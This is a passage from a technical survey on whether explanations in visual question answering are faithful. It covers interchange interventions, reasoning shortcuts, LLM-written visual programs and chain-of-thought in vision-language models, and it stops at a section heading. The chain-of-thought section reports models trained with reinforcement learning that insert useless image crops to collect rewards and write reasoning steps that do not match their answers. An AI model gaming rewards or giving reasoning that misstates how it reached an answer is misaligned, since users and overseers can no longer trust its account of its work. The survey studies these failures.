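The map a weights the image features x, and c represents the instruction from the question. For "What color is the dog?", copying B's map into the run on A makes the module read A's features at the place where B's dog was. If A has a sofa there, the network should name the sofa's color. But if find's output is taken to represent a particular dog, the network should name the color of B's dog. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether the label refers to a location or a particular dog.

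Networks that use candidate boxes have a similar difficulty, because the seventh box in one photograph is unrelated to the seventh box in another. Subramanian and colleagues' Sum-count wouldn't be affected, since it only adds probabilities. But their Graph-count merges overlapping boxes, so the experimenter would have to transfer the boxes' coordinates along with the probabilities.

The simplest solution is to keep the image and change the question, as in the example with the black dogs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does this with vision-language models. It runs a model twice on the same altered picture, once with a prompt for an object's visible color and once with a prompt for its usual color, and swaps internal states between the runs.

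Another solution is to use pairs of images that differ in one respect. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits a single object, attribute or relation in a photograph. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of images for counting questions. All are on canvases of 768 by 768 pixels, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. As a check, it takes the swapped state from an unrelated image with matching counts, though only for 12 pairs. For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors the photograph and keeps only the pairs where a model answers correctly for both images.

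There appears to be no published interchange intervention on a module network or on MAC. Johnson and colleagues exchanged whole modules, and Hudson and Manning retrained MAC without some of its parts, but neither replaced an intermediate result. CLEVR would suit the test well. A researcher could render two versions of a scene that differ only in the color of one cube, then run the question's program on the scene descriptions to predict the answer after any swap.

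### Training a network to match an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used swaps for training as well as for testing. Interchange intervention training makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm, and its loss compares their two answers, whereas the loss in ordinary training compares the network's answer with the correct one. If the interchange loss falls to zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

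Geiger and colleagues' visual task uses a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The algorithm identifies all four digits and then looks up the one the pointer selects. They divided an early layer of an image-recognition network, ResNet-18, into quadrants and assigned each quadrant to the digit directly below it. Every image has the same layout, so objects can't be in the wrong place.

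The training images never contained 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and excluded other digits from the two bottom positions. The test required the network to handle these missing combinations.

| Training method | Correct answers, training data | Correct answers, test data | Interchange accuracy, training data | Interchange accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
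| Answers and digit labels | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Images with exchanged quadrants | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and digit labels | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Interchange training, swaps within one position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Training with digit labels, a form of supervision for step correctness, led the network to make each digit identifiable from its quadrant. Used alone, this training raised interchange accuracy on the training data by only about half a point. At least in this network, correct intermediate information and its causal use can thus be trained separately.

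The improvement on the test data has a simpler explanation than the algorithm's structure. Full interchange training also moves intermediate results between positions, so the network trains with a 1 at the top right even though no training image has a 1 there. When trained without these moves, the network failed the test almost completely, despite having the best interchange accuracy on the training data. Swapping quadrants in the images themselves produced most of the same gain.

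The choice of layer also limits what these numbers show. The quadrants lie near the input, and Geiger and colleagues found that layers closer to the output didn't work. This early, a swap moves everything about a quadrant, including the handwriting, so it is much like exchanging the digits in the picture. The high accuracy shows that the network keeps the four digits apart and combines them correctly, but not that it has already identified a digit at that layer.

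The two training methods differed more on a language task with pairs of sentences. Networks trained on new examples made by exchanging phrases answered almost perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy, whereas those given interchange training scored high on both measures. In a third task, a network had to follow commands in a grid world, such as walking to a small red circle. Interchange training raised interchange accuracy from 35.6% to 65.2% for unfamiliar combinations of size and shape, but interchange accuracy reached only 5.2% for unfamiliar directions.

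### Networks that read the ink instead of the digit

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar task in networks much closer to module networks. Each image has three colored digits, and a pointer selects the left or right one. The task is to determine whether the selected digit is at least 5. A separate small network processes each digit and passes on a single number between −1 and 1, meant to indicate whether the digit is large.

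In the images available for observation, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained only on such images answered 100% of held-out questions correctly, but they did so by reading the color. Khanzadeh and colleagues intervened by recoloring digits or swapping them for digits of the other size. A description in which the networks read the digit's shape mispredicted the results of 32% of these interventions.

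Swapping internal numbers between the original images would probably not have revealed this. The number for a red 7 is high whether the network reads its shape or its color, so copying it into another run has the predicted effect either way. Swaps can't separate features that always occur together in the images used, just as human annotation couldn't distinguish a cube detector from a detector of cubes in four colors. Testing the network on a green 7 would show whether it reads shape or color.

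In three further networks, a separate component read the pointer directly, so changing the number that was supposed to represent the pointer had no effect on the answer. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested these networks with a procedure that selects only interventions for which the remaining candidate explanations predict different results, and certifies the remaining explanations once their predictions no longer differ. Every candidate included the assumption that the pointer's number affected the answer, so the procedure never checked it. When the permitted interventions included setting that number, 97% of the runs with the widest range of interventions ended in an invalid certificate. Twenty additional interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

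An experimenter who uses swaps only to choose between two programs for a module network could make the same mistake. Both programs may contain find[dogs] even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Swaps in vision-language models

Researchers working on vision-language models usually call this method activation patching. These models process an image as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, most of which correspond to a small patch of the image.

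*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of an intermediate result with an unexpected meaning, in a vision transformer trained to count. One image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A. Copying A's token from a middle layer of the two-object run into the same place in the one-object run changed the count from 1 to 2, although A is present in both images. A's token evidently contained information about the whole image, so "object A" would be a misleading label for it.

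*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) ran nine models on altered pictures, such as a blue banana, and replaced some of their internal states with those from a run on the normal version. Replacing the last token's state, from which a model generates its answer, left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged. Replacing the text tokens' states changed at most 2%, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. *Getting to the Point* (2026) swapped image tokens between pictures with different numbers of objects, one layer at a time. The models showed a common pattern in which the image tokens influenced the count up to a certain depth and mattered little after that.

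These experiments show where a model holds the information it uses. Replacing all the image tokens in an early layer is almost the same as showing the model a different picture, so it does not test any particular reasoning step. The experiments also do not start from a program that predicts a specific answer for each swap, which interchange intervention accuracy requires.

A token's location also doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects the output. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured each image token's causal contribution to the output and its patch's overlap with the relevant object. The correlation was low in every layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and also in larger models including InternVL-2 and DeepSeek-VL. In such models, a token over a dog may contribute little to an answer about the dog.

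### The objection from flexible mappings

In most networks, nothing is labelled "sum of the first two numbers" or "dogs". Researchers have to find the part that plays the role of each step, and it may be spread over many neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a reversible function φ that converts a layer's vector h into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between runs a and b, and converts the result back:

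h′ = φ⁻¹(selected coordinates of φ(h_b), remaining coordinates of φ(h_a))

Training adjusts φ until the answers after such swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can succeed for any algorithm if the mapping φ is flexible enough. Their theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task. Under these conditions, the vector h identifies the input exactly. The mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and supply a vector that makes the network give that answer. The agreement comes from the mapping, which in effect runs the algorithm.

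Their experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. It exceeded 80% in untrained networks on a task that involves comparing pairs of objects.

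One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the coordinates. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on names, the success of linear mappings roughly followed the model's progress at the task, as one would hope. But they admit that they can't formally justify the restriction, and there is evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly.

Simple mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates to look for the step in two-digit addition that carries a one to the tens in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The swaps had strong effects of the predicted kind. But deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it evidently didn't need them to add.

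This happened because the mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the model's internal space. One distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along the other changed the answer by ten. A swap in the new coordinates made the first direction control the second, although the model itself did not use it that way. With the same method, the researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether a different model preferred a singular or plural verb. Agreement after swaps is therefore necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient. The researchers note, however, that models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so the deletion test is not conclusive.

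*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) responds to the original theorem by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any suitable mapping exists, however contrived. But people want explanations that predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that. The experiment with names supports this argument, because the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training.

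This reply is persuasive, but it implies that high interchange accuracy on the inputs used to find the mapping is not enough. Researchers also have to show that the mapping works on other inputs.

### What a module's name fixes in advance

A module network avoids most of this difficulty because its label already identifies the result to swap. The output of find[dogs] is a map, and the program specifies what the next module should do with it. The experimenter copies the map directly, with no φ to train and no neurons to search for, so a successful swap can't be due to a complex mapping. This makes the test harder to pass by accident. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, mappings that left the neurons unchanged generally had the lowest accuracy of the three types, even though a search chose which neurons to swap.

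The experimenter still has some freedom in interpreting the map. If find gives a dog a value of 0.6, the experimenter has to decide whether the program should count it, and the problem of positions requires another decision. Changing these rules after seeing the results would raise a smaller version of the same objection, so the experimenter should fix them beforehand and report how often the predictions fail.

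A fixed location is also less informative when a module passes on more than its label suggests. In Johnson and colleagues' network, copying the whole stack of feature maps from "find the red cubes" might also transfer information about the cubes' material, their neighbors and perhaps the answer itself. The swap would then often succeed for reasons unrelated to red cubes. TbD's masks can carry less of this extra information. In either network, pairs whose predicted answer after the swap differs from both ordinary answers would detect a transferred answer.

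The objection applies more strongly to MAC than to either of them. MAC's memory is easy to copy from one run to another, but its steps have no names from which to predict the effect of a swap. A researcher who thought step 3 found the sphere in front of the block might revise that interpretation until it matched the results of the swaps. To rule this out, the researcher could write down an interpretation of every step for one set of questions and then test it, unchanged, on another.

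## Systems that execute a symbolic program

A module's name determines which result to swap, but the module is a trained network that may not do what its name suggests. Some systems avoid this problem by replacing the trained modules with ordinary code. A neural network first describes the image in symbols, and a program then computes the answer from those symbols alone.

NS-VQA, which Yi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an early example. According to Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, it turns the image into a table of attributes and answers the question by manipulating that table. For the photograph of two black dogs and a white one, the table might be:

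| Object | Type | Color |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | black |
| 2 | dog | black |
| 3 | dog | white |

In count(filter[black](find[dogs])), find keeps the rows whose type is "dog", filter keeps those whose color is "black", and count returns the number of rows left. None of these steps is learned, so find can't also select by color. Count receives neither the image nor the question, so it can't use the question's wording or count the dogs directly from the image. The trace therefore shows the actual steps that produced the answer.

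The table can still be wrong. If the network mistakes a dark brown dog for a black one, the trace accurately records how that mistake led to the wrong count, and a reader can spot the mistake by looking at the photograph. A worse problem arises if a symbol consistently means something other than its name suggests. How likely this is depends on the training. NS-VQA learned its attributes from labelled scenes. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, introduced by Mao and colleagues in 2019, learned its concepts from questions and answers, with no labels for which objects were black. Every operation it uses is differentiable, so training can use the error in the answer to improve object recognition. Its steps therefore pass on probabilities, which can leak extra information much as TbD's masks can.

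To explain an answer faithfully, the program also has to run when the system answers, not only during training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called the semantic loss, in which the rules only add a penalty to the training loss. After training, the network predicts the answer directly, without using the rules. An explanation that derived the answer from the rules would be plausible, but it would not describe how the network computed it.

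### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but attaches its symbols to the wrong things. Researchers had noticed such cases earlier but began to study them formally in 2023.

In the overview's main example, a network receives an image from a car's dashboard camera and produces probabilities for two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian". Under a fixed rule, the car must stop if either is present. A common type of system computes

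P(answer) = Σ_c [c implies the answer] × P(c)

where c runs over all combinations of symbols, and the bracket is 1 if the combination leads to that answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, independently of each other. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the network exchanges the two values, the result is still 0.92, so the loss is the same and training doesn't favor either version.

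If a car's network confuses pedestrians with red lights, its explanation for stopping may cite a red light when there was only a pedestrian. This becomes dangerous if the rules change. Marconato and colleagues add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would then drive on even with a pedestrian in the street.

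### Swapping red and blue

The same thing can happen in question answering. Suppose a system learns only from the question "Do these two objects have the same color?" One network labels each object "red" or "blue", and a fixed rule compares the labels. The table shows what happens if the network swaps the two labels.

| Objects | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Answer with either |
|---|---|---|---|
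| red, red | red, red | blue, blue | yes |
| red, blue | red, blue | blue, red | no |
| blue, red | blue, red | red, blue | no |
| blue, blue | blue, blue | red, red | yes |

Every answer is correct, and more training data would not help because every new question has the same symmetry. With CLEVR's eight colors, all 8! = 40,320 one-to-one assignments of names to colors work equally well, but only one is right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries in the constraints a system must satisfy.

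The tests in the previous two sections would not reveal the swap. The system would pass the deletion test for visual grounding, because its answer depends on the right objects and would change if they were deleted. It would also pass an interchange intervention, which tests causal use, because copying a label from another image changes the answer exactly as the program predicts. Only a comparison with human annotation would show that every color label is wrong.

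Questions that name a color rule out swapped labels, since a system that had swapped red with another color would answer "Is the cube red?" incorrectly. If the training questions fix the meaning of k of the eight color names, (8 − k)! assignments remain, so fixing seven leaves only one. CLEVR contains many questions that name colors, so the Concept Learner is unlikely to confuse red with blue there. If it were trained on CoGenT's Condition A, its symbol for cubes could still depend on their color, as happened with TbD's modules.

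### When answers are enough

In some tasks, the answers do determine what the symbols mean. Marconato and colleagues report a condition, proved in 2023, for systems that apply the same recognition network separately to each of k objects. If each possible value leads to a different answer when all k objects share it, the answers can fix the meaning of every symbol.

The same-color question fails this condition, because two red objects and two blue ones both lead to "yes". Addition satisfies it, because two zeros add up to 0 and two ones to 2. A network can therefore learn to read handwritten digits from only the sums of pairs, if the training pairs are varied enough. If the only pair were a 4 and a 5, the network could read every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6, because the sum would still be 9.

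Even under this condition, the symbols can be much less accurate than the answers. When errors are rare, the upper bound on the symbols' error rate is proportional to the k-th root of the answers' error rate. For pairs (k = 2), ignoring the constant factor, 1% wrong answers would allow up to 10% wrong symbols.

Without the restriction to one shared recognition network, the guarantee requires far more. According to a theorem from 2024, a sufficiently flexible network can answer perfectly with arbitrarily wrong symbols unless each answer fits only one combination of symbols. Two objects that can each have one of eight colors have 64 possible color combinations. The answer "yes, the same color" fits 8 of them and "no" fits 56, so neither meets the condition. Most questions about photographs are even further from meeting it, since a "yes" fits countless scenes. But the theorem only shows that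 such a network exists, and training may still produce a better one.

### Finding and reducing shortcuts

Researchers can't detect a shortcut from accuracy on the training task, but they can analyze the task before training to see whether one is possible. They write the training questions and answers as constraints and look for assignments of symbols that satisfy all of them. According to a 2025 result that Marconato and colleagues discuss, the answers determine the symbols only if there is exactly one such assignment. A quicker check is whether two values can be swapped without violating a constraint. If they can, the task allows a shortcut. If no two values can be swapped, the task may still allow other shortcuts.

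Another approach is to train several networks and compare their symbols. Marconato and colleagues include such ensembles among the methods for making a system aware of its own shortcuts. Disagreement about symbols is more informative than the differences between seeds in MAC, which proved little because several orders of reasoning can be correct. If one network labels an object red and another labels it blue, at least one is wrong, even if both answer every question correctly. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

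A small number of labels can remove many shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) trains networks to recognize concepts by their similarity to stored examples, with only one labelled example per concept. On a task with handwritten digits, this raised the average F1 for the concepts to 96%, from 4% with DeepProbLog, a standard system that combines neural networks with logic. On a task with geometric shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%. One label can have such a large effect because a network that swaps two color names makes the same mistake on every object of those colors. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of one concept lie close together in the network's internal space. This is more plausible for digits than for all the things in photographs that could be described as "old" or "made of plastic".

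Swapped names are relatively easy to repair, since a person who notices the swap can rename the symbols. But renaming can't fix a "red light" symbol that responds to both red lights and pedestrians. The network has to learn to tell the two apart, for instance from a second task, such as the emergency rule, that treats them differently.

### Programs written by language models

By 2023, researchers had begun to build systems that need no training on the task. A language model writes a program that calls existing vision models. The vision models learned words such as "dog" in earlier training, typically from pictures of dogs paired with the word, so this approach avoids the shortcuts that come from training only on answers.

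In VisProg, the system from *Visual Programming* (2022), an interpreter runs the program line by line and stores each result under a name. Each module also produces a visual summary of its inputs and outputs. The interpreter joins these into a "visual rationale", which users can check for faulty logic or wrong intermediate results.

ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses the language model Codex to write a program in ordinary Python for each question. The prompt lists the available functions with descriptions and examples, but omits the code behind them. For the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", about a photograph of children and muffins, the program calls find("muffin") and find("kid"), counts 8 muffins and 2 children, divides and returns 4. On GQA, ViperGPT answered 48.1% of questions correctly, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, a general vision-language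 model that ViperGPT calls for simple visual questions.

Surís and colleagues write that the modules in earlier module networks are "not faithful to their intended tasks", whereas their own approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". They also call the intermediate values a fully faithful interpretation of how the model reached its answer.

The guarantee holds for the Python steps. The program divides 8 by 2, and the answer depends on both counts. The detector and the counting step also cannot merge in the way Subramanian and colleagues found, because they are not trained together. But the guarantee applies only to the program as written, and much of the work happens inside the models that the program calls.

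### Calls that hand over the question

ViperGPT's programs can send a question about an image region to BLIP-2 with simple_query, or a text question to GPT-3 with llm_query. For the request "Drink with zero alcohol", the program finds the drinks, then uses BLIP-2 to identify each one and GPT-3 to determine whether it contains alcohol. This trace is useful because a person can check each name from BLIP-2 and each reply from GPT-3.

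In another example, the user asks what the founder of one car's brand would say to the founder of another's. The program identifies the two brands and their founders, then passes the rest of the question to GPT-3, which writes a speech. The trace shows which founder GPT-3 was asked to speak as, but not why it chose the words it did.

Wan and colleagues give an even clearer example from VisProg, in which the question is "Which kind of material is used to make the large door?" The program locates the door, crops the image around it, and asks a vision-language model "What kind of material is used to make the large door?" The program has narrowed the image, but the model still receives almost the whole question. It could answer "wood" because most doors are wooden, and the trace would look the same as if it had recognized the material. Deletion tests and human annotation are therefore as necessary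 for this call as they were for the older networks.

In the extreme case, a program could be a single line that passes the user's question and the full image to BLIP-2. This program would be faithful by construction, but it would not explain how BLIP-2 reached the answer. How much a faithful program explains therefore depends on how detailed it is.

Dividing a question into steps can lower accuracy. In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) built a ViperGPT-style system that uses the model PaLI-3 to answer visual questions. Their programs scored 33.4% on GQA, while PaLI-3 scored 40.1% when it answered the questions alone. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap with InternVL1.5, which scored 63.2% alone and 56.3% inside VisProg.

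For multiple-choice questions about videos, ViperGPT's program collects information about the video, then calls a language model, GPT-3, to choose the answer that best fits that information. Stanic and colleagues' version of this design scored 61.0% on the benchmark NExT-QA, but a language model without the vision tools scored 53.3%. The final model may therefore choose many answers because they sound likely, regardless of what the program found.

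### When the program doesn't produce the answer

If the program crashes, many of these systems send the question to a vision-language model and return its answer. The displayed program did not contribute to that answer, so the guarantee doesn't apply unless the system reports the switch.

*PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to suspicious answers. Before writing the program, a language model writes tests for the answer's form and type. For "What appliance is above the bananas?", the tests check that the answer is one or two words of text and names an appliance. If the answer fails, the system uses BLIP-2's answer instead. The tests are also included in the prompt for the program, which helps the language model write it.

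With the language model Llama 3 8B, ViperGPT's programs failed on 3.3% of GQA questions and PropTest's on 10.0%, mostly because an answer did not pass a test. Even without the fallback, PropTest was more accurate than ViperGPT (43.8% against 39.1%), so its programs were better. The fallback raised PropTest's accuracy to 46.1%.

Once the program was written, running the tests raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 45.8%. For that small gain, PropTest replaced the program's answer with one from an opaque model on about 8% of questions, leaving those answers without an explanation.

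*VisualCoding* (October 2026) uses programs that return a value together with diagnostic information. Its rules don't allow a model's direct answer to replace a failed run, so failures stay visible. The programs may still call models for perception, so individual steps can be as opaque as in ViperGPT.

### ViperGPT's intervention experiment

Surís and colleagues also wanted to know which modules caused errors, but they had no correct intermediate results to compare with. Comparing questions that use a module with those that don't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

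They therefore disabled one module at a time by replacing its output with a default that carries no information. For instance, find would return the whole image whatever it was asked to find. They reran the same programs and measured how far performance fell on the examples that use that module. The task was to draw a box around an object described in words, and the score was the overlap with the correct box. Vision modules and Python operations were about equally important.

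This experiment directly tests causal use. Its results are also easier to interpret than they would be for MAC, because a Python program can't recover from a changed step unless its code is written to do so.

However, the experiment measures how much accuracy depends on a module, not how often the module is wrong. Disabling either an excellent detector or a mediocre one could cause a large drop in accuracy. To locate errors, an experimenter would have to replace the module's output with the correct one and count how many answers improve. GQA's annotated scenes would make this possible for many questions. The drop in accuracy is also an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer depended on a particular step.

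### Right answers from wrong programs

A program can run exactly as written and still not answer the user's question. Stanic and colleagues describe a program for "return the second person from the right" that sorts the people from left to right but then takes the second in the list instead of the second-last. It returns the wrong person when there are four people in the picture, but the correct one by luck when there are three, because the middle person is second from both sides.

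In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) inspected 100 programs that the language model CodeLlama-7B had written for GQA questions and that had produced the right answer. According to the abstract, 33% of these programs were wrong, and the version published in 2025 as *ViUniT* repeats this figure. The introduction of the 2024 version reports that only 33% were correct, but this is evidently a mistake. It adds that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed significant rewriting, and 23% is 70% of 33%.

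A second evaluation in the same paper gives a lower rate. Two experienced Python programmers rated 100 programs from 0 (correct) to 3 (irrelevant to the question), and the paper counts 77% as fully correct. But the supplement to *ViUniT* (2025) shows that this category includes ratings up to 1, which means the program answers the question but "has some issues". The raters also agreed only moderately, with a kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) of 0.24 on the full scale and 0.59 when the scale was reduced to two categories.

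Estimates of how many programs behind correct answers were incorrect or irrelevant range from 14%, by the most lenient count, to 33%. The rate depends on how strict the judge is and on which language model writes the programs, in this case CodeLlama-7B, which was small even in 2024. Still, a reader who trusted every program that gave a correct answer would often have accepted faulty reasoning.

*Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) trains a language model to write better programs using rewards based on existing annotations, because no correct programs are available to learn from. Panagopoulou and colleagues object that rewarding correct answers can also favor programs that reach them for the wrong reason.

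### Testing programs on generated images

ViUniT borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer runs code on inputs with known results. Here the inputs are images. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer a correct program should return. A selection step first picks one test for each possible answer, then adds the descriptions that differ most from those already chosen. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures.

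The system runs each candidate program on these pictures and keeps the one with the highest average score. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and a program that crashes loses 0.1. The system then runs the chosen program on the original photograph to get the final answer.

The supplement gives an example for the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" One candidate program answers "yes" if it finds anything plastic or any table. It would be right about a photograph of a plastic table, and the answer alone would not show that the program was wrong. It answers "yes" for all five generated images and so passes only three of the tests, while the chosen program passes all five.

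But that program also has a mistake. It looks for tables and then, once for each table, checks whether the *whole picture* matches "plastic". A reader who skims the code would think it checks each table. A picture of a wooden table with plastic chairs might expose the mistake, but the five tests evidently didn't.

With five candidate programs and five tests, CodeLlama-7B's accuracy on GQA rose from 36.0% to 49.3%. Choosing the programs' most common answer, without the tests, reached 42.5%, so about half of the gain came from having several programs. The share of programs rated fully correct rose from 77% to 86%, and the share rated incorrect or irrelevant fell from 14% to 5%. The paper's claim of 40% fewer programs that are right for the wrong reasons evidently refers to the drop from 23% to 14% in programs that were not fully correct. If the two samples of 100 were independent, the margin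 of error on that 9-point difference is nearly 11 points, but the drop in incorrect or irrelevant programs is just statistically significant by the usual standard.

The tests are often wrong. Three annotators checked 300 of them and found the expected answer correct for 75% of the images overall and 68% on GQA. The most common error was an object missing from the generated image. A sound program can also fail because the detector misses something in a generated image, so a low score doesn't prove that the logic is faulty. However, Panagopoulou and colleagues inspected 40 samples in which the program failed the tests but answered correctly, and judged 65% of these programs unreliable.

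ViUniT can also reject a program and use a fallback model, which raises accuracy but loses the program's explanation of the answer. A single CodeLlama-7B program per question scored 36.0% on GQA. The score rose to 44.9% when BLIP-2 answered after a crash, and to 54.2% when BLIP-2 also answered after a program failed too many tests. The most accurate version therefore leaves the most questions to an opaque model. The tests do at least provide a reason for the switch, and the remaining programs are more likely to be sound.

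### Errors in the vision models

Wan and colleagues viewed the programs more favorably. In December 2025 they reported an error analysis of VisProg on 100 examples each from GQA, NLVR2 and a set of questions about Open Images photographs. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs.

This result is compatible with the findings of Panagopoulou and colleagues. Wan and colleagues used a much stronger language model, DeepSeek-V3, and VisProg's short list of modules leaves less room for mistakes than free-form Python code. They also looked for the causes of wrong answers, so their analysis leaves out faulty programs that happen to give the right answer. Their result is good evidence that better programs alone would not make VisProg much more accurate, but weaker evidence that the programs behind its correct answers are sound.

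Wan and colleagues tried to improve the vision models by training them on the final answers. A VisProg program normally passes on only the most likely result of each step, which prevents the training signal from reaching the vision models. Their method, EVPG, keeps the probabilities of all the alternatives and combines them according to the program. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2, and from 44.9% to 64.9% on Open Images.

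But this brings back answer-only training, and reasoning shortcuts with it. One of their examples is "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" The program asks about each object separately and combines the replies by

P(no) = P(laptop: no) × P(chair: no)

If the correct answer to such a training question is "yes", training lowers this product, which it can do by lowering either factor. Even if only the chair is plastic, training also pushes the vision model toward calling the laptop plastic. The same thing happens with the red light and the pedestrian.

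Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy is a poor guide here. They damaged some of the training programs by randomly replacing modules or their inputs. With 20% of the programs damaged, GQA accuracy was 54.6%, practically the same as without damage. With half damaged, it was 53.6%, still 2.6 points above the untrained version. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. The result also means training can raise accuracy even when many of the steps it trains are wrong.

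Some evidence suggests that the models did learn the individual steps. After training on GQA, VisProg with InternVL1.5 improved by 4.1 points on the Open Images questions, which it had not trained on. The same model trained without programs improved by 1.7 points. If the sub-answers had been useful only in combination on GQA, they would probably not have transferred this well. A direct test would score the replies about the laptop and the chair separately against GQA's object annotations, even when the final answer was correct.

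## Written reasoning steps in vision-language models

Before language models wrote programs or long chains of reasoning, Wu and Mooney tried to tie written explanations to the image regions a VQA network had used (*Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, 2018). For the question "What sport is pictured?", their system answers "surfing" and adds "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard". Matching colors link words in the explanation to objects in the photograph.

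A second network writes the explanation after the first has answered. It receives the features that the first network attended to and learns from explanations that people wrote for 29,459 questions. But a person may mention things that the network never used, so Wu and Mooney filtered the explanations. They used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each object contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of estimates, which is 1 when the same objects matter in the same proportions. About 30% of the human explanations failed this check. Wu and Mooney also left out questions that the network had answered wrongly, which reduced the training set to about 15,000 explanations.

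The average similarity was 0.38 after training on 15,000 random explanations and 0.45 after training on the filtered ones. Adding a loss that rewards similarity raised it to 0.56, though that gain is partly circular because the loss optimizes the score itself. The filtered explanations also did better in a separate check with LIME, a method that hides objects at random and records the effect on the answer.

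This is evidence that the explanation refers to objects that mattered for the answer. It doesn't show that "riding a wave" affected the network's decision. The sentence can't have influenced the answer, because the answering network had already finished.

### Steps that come before the answer

Current vision-language models usually reverse this order and write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate one token at a time, and each token can depend on the image, the question and everything written so far. Some models, such as DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner (both from 2025), can also call a tool during reasoning that enlarges part of the image and adds the crop to the sequence as further image tokens.

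Written reasoning steps can affect the model's answer, but they don't have to. When the model answers "red" to a question about a truck's color, it still has access to the original image and the question, and may get the answer directly from those.

Training often does not ensure that the written steps are faithful either. Many of these models learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer and the required format. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, point out that such rewards encourage a model to include image crops even if they show nothing useful. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, in *Faithful GRPO*, found that models trained in a similar way often write steps that are inconsistent with their final answers. The steps may also come too late to affect the answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics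 and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, studied 18 models and found "answer inertia", in which the reasoning reinforces an early commitment to an answer.

The modules in a module network are guaranteed to run in the listed order, whatever each one computes, and so are the lines of a generated program. A chain of thought guarantees only that the text came before the answer and that the model could use it. If the text describes finding the dogs and then selecting the black ones, the model may have done this in two operations, in one, or not at all.

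Papers on written steps use "faithful" in two senses. In some, a faithful step describes the image correctly, which corresponds to step correctness. In others, it reflects how the model reached its answer, which requires causal use. Suppose a model misreads a red truck as orange, writes "The truck is orange" and answers "orange" for that reason. Its step is faithful only in the second sense. If another model writes "The truck is red" but answers "red" only because that is a common answer, its step is faithful only in the first sense.

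### Checking the steps against the image

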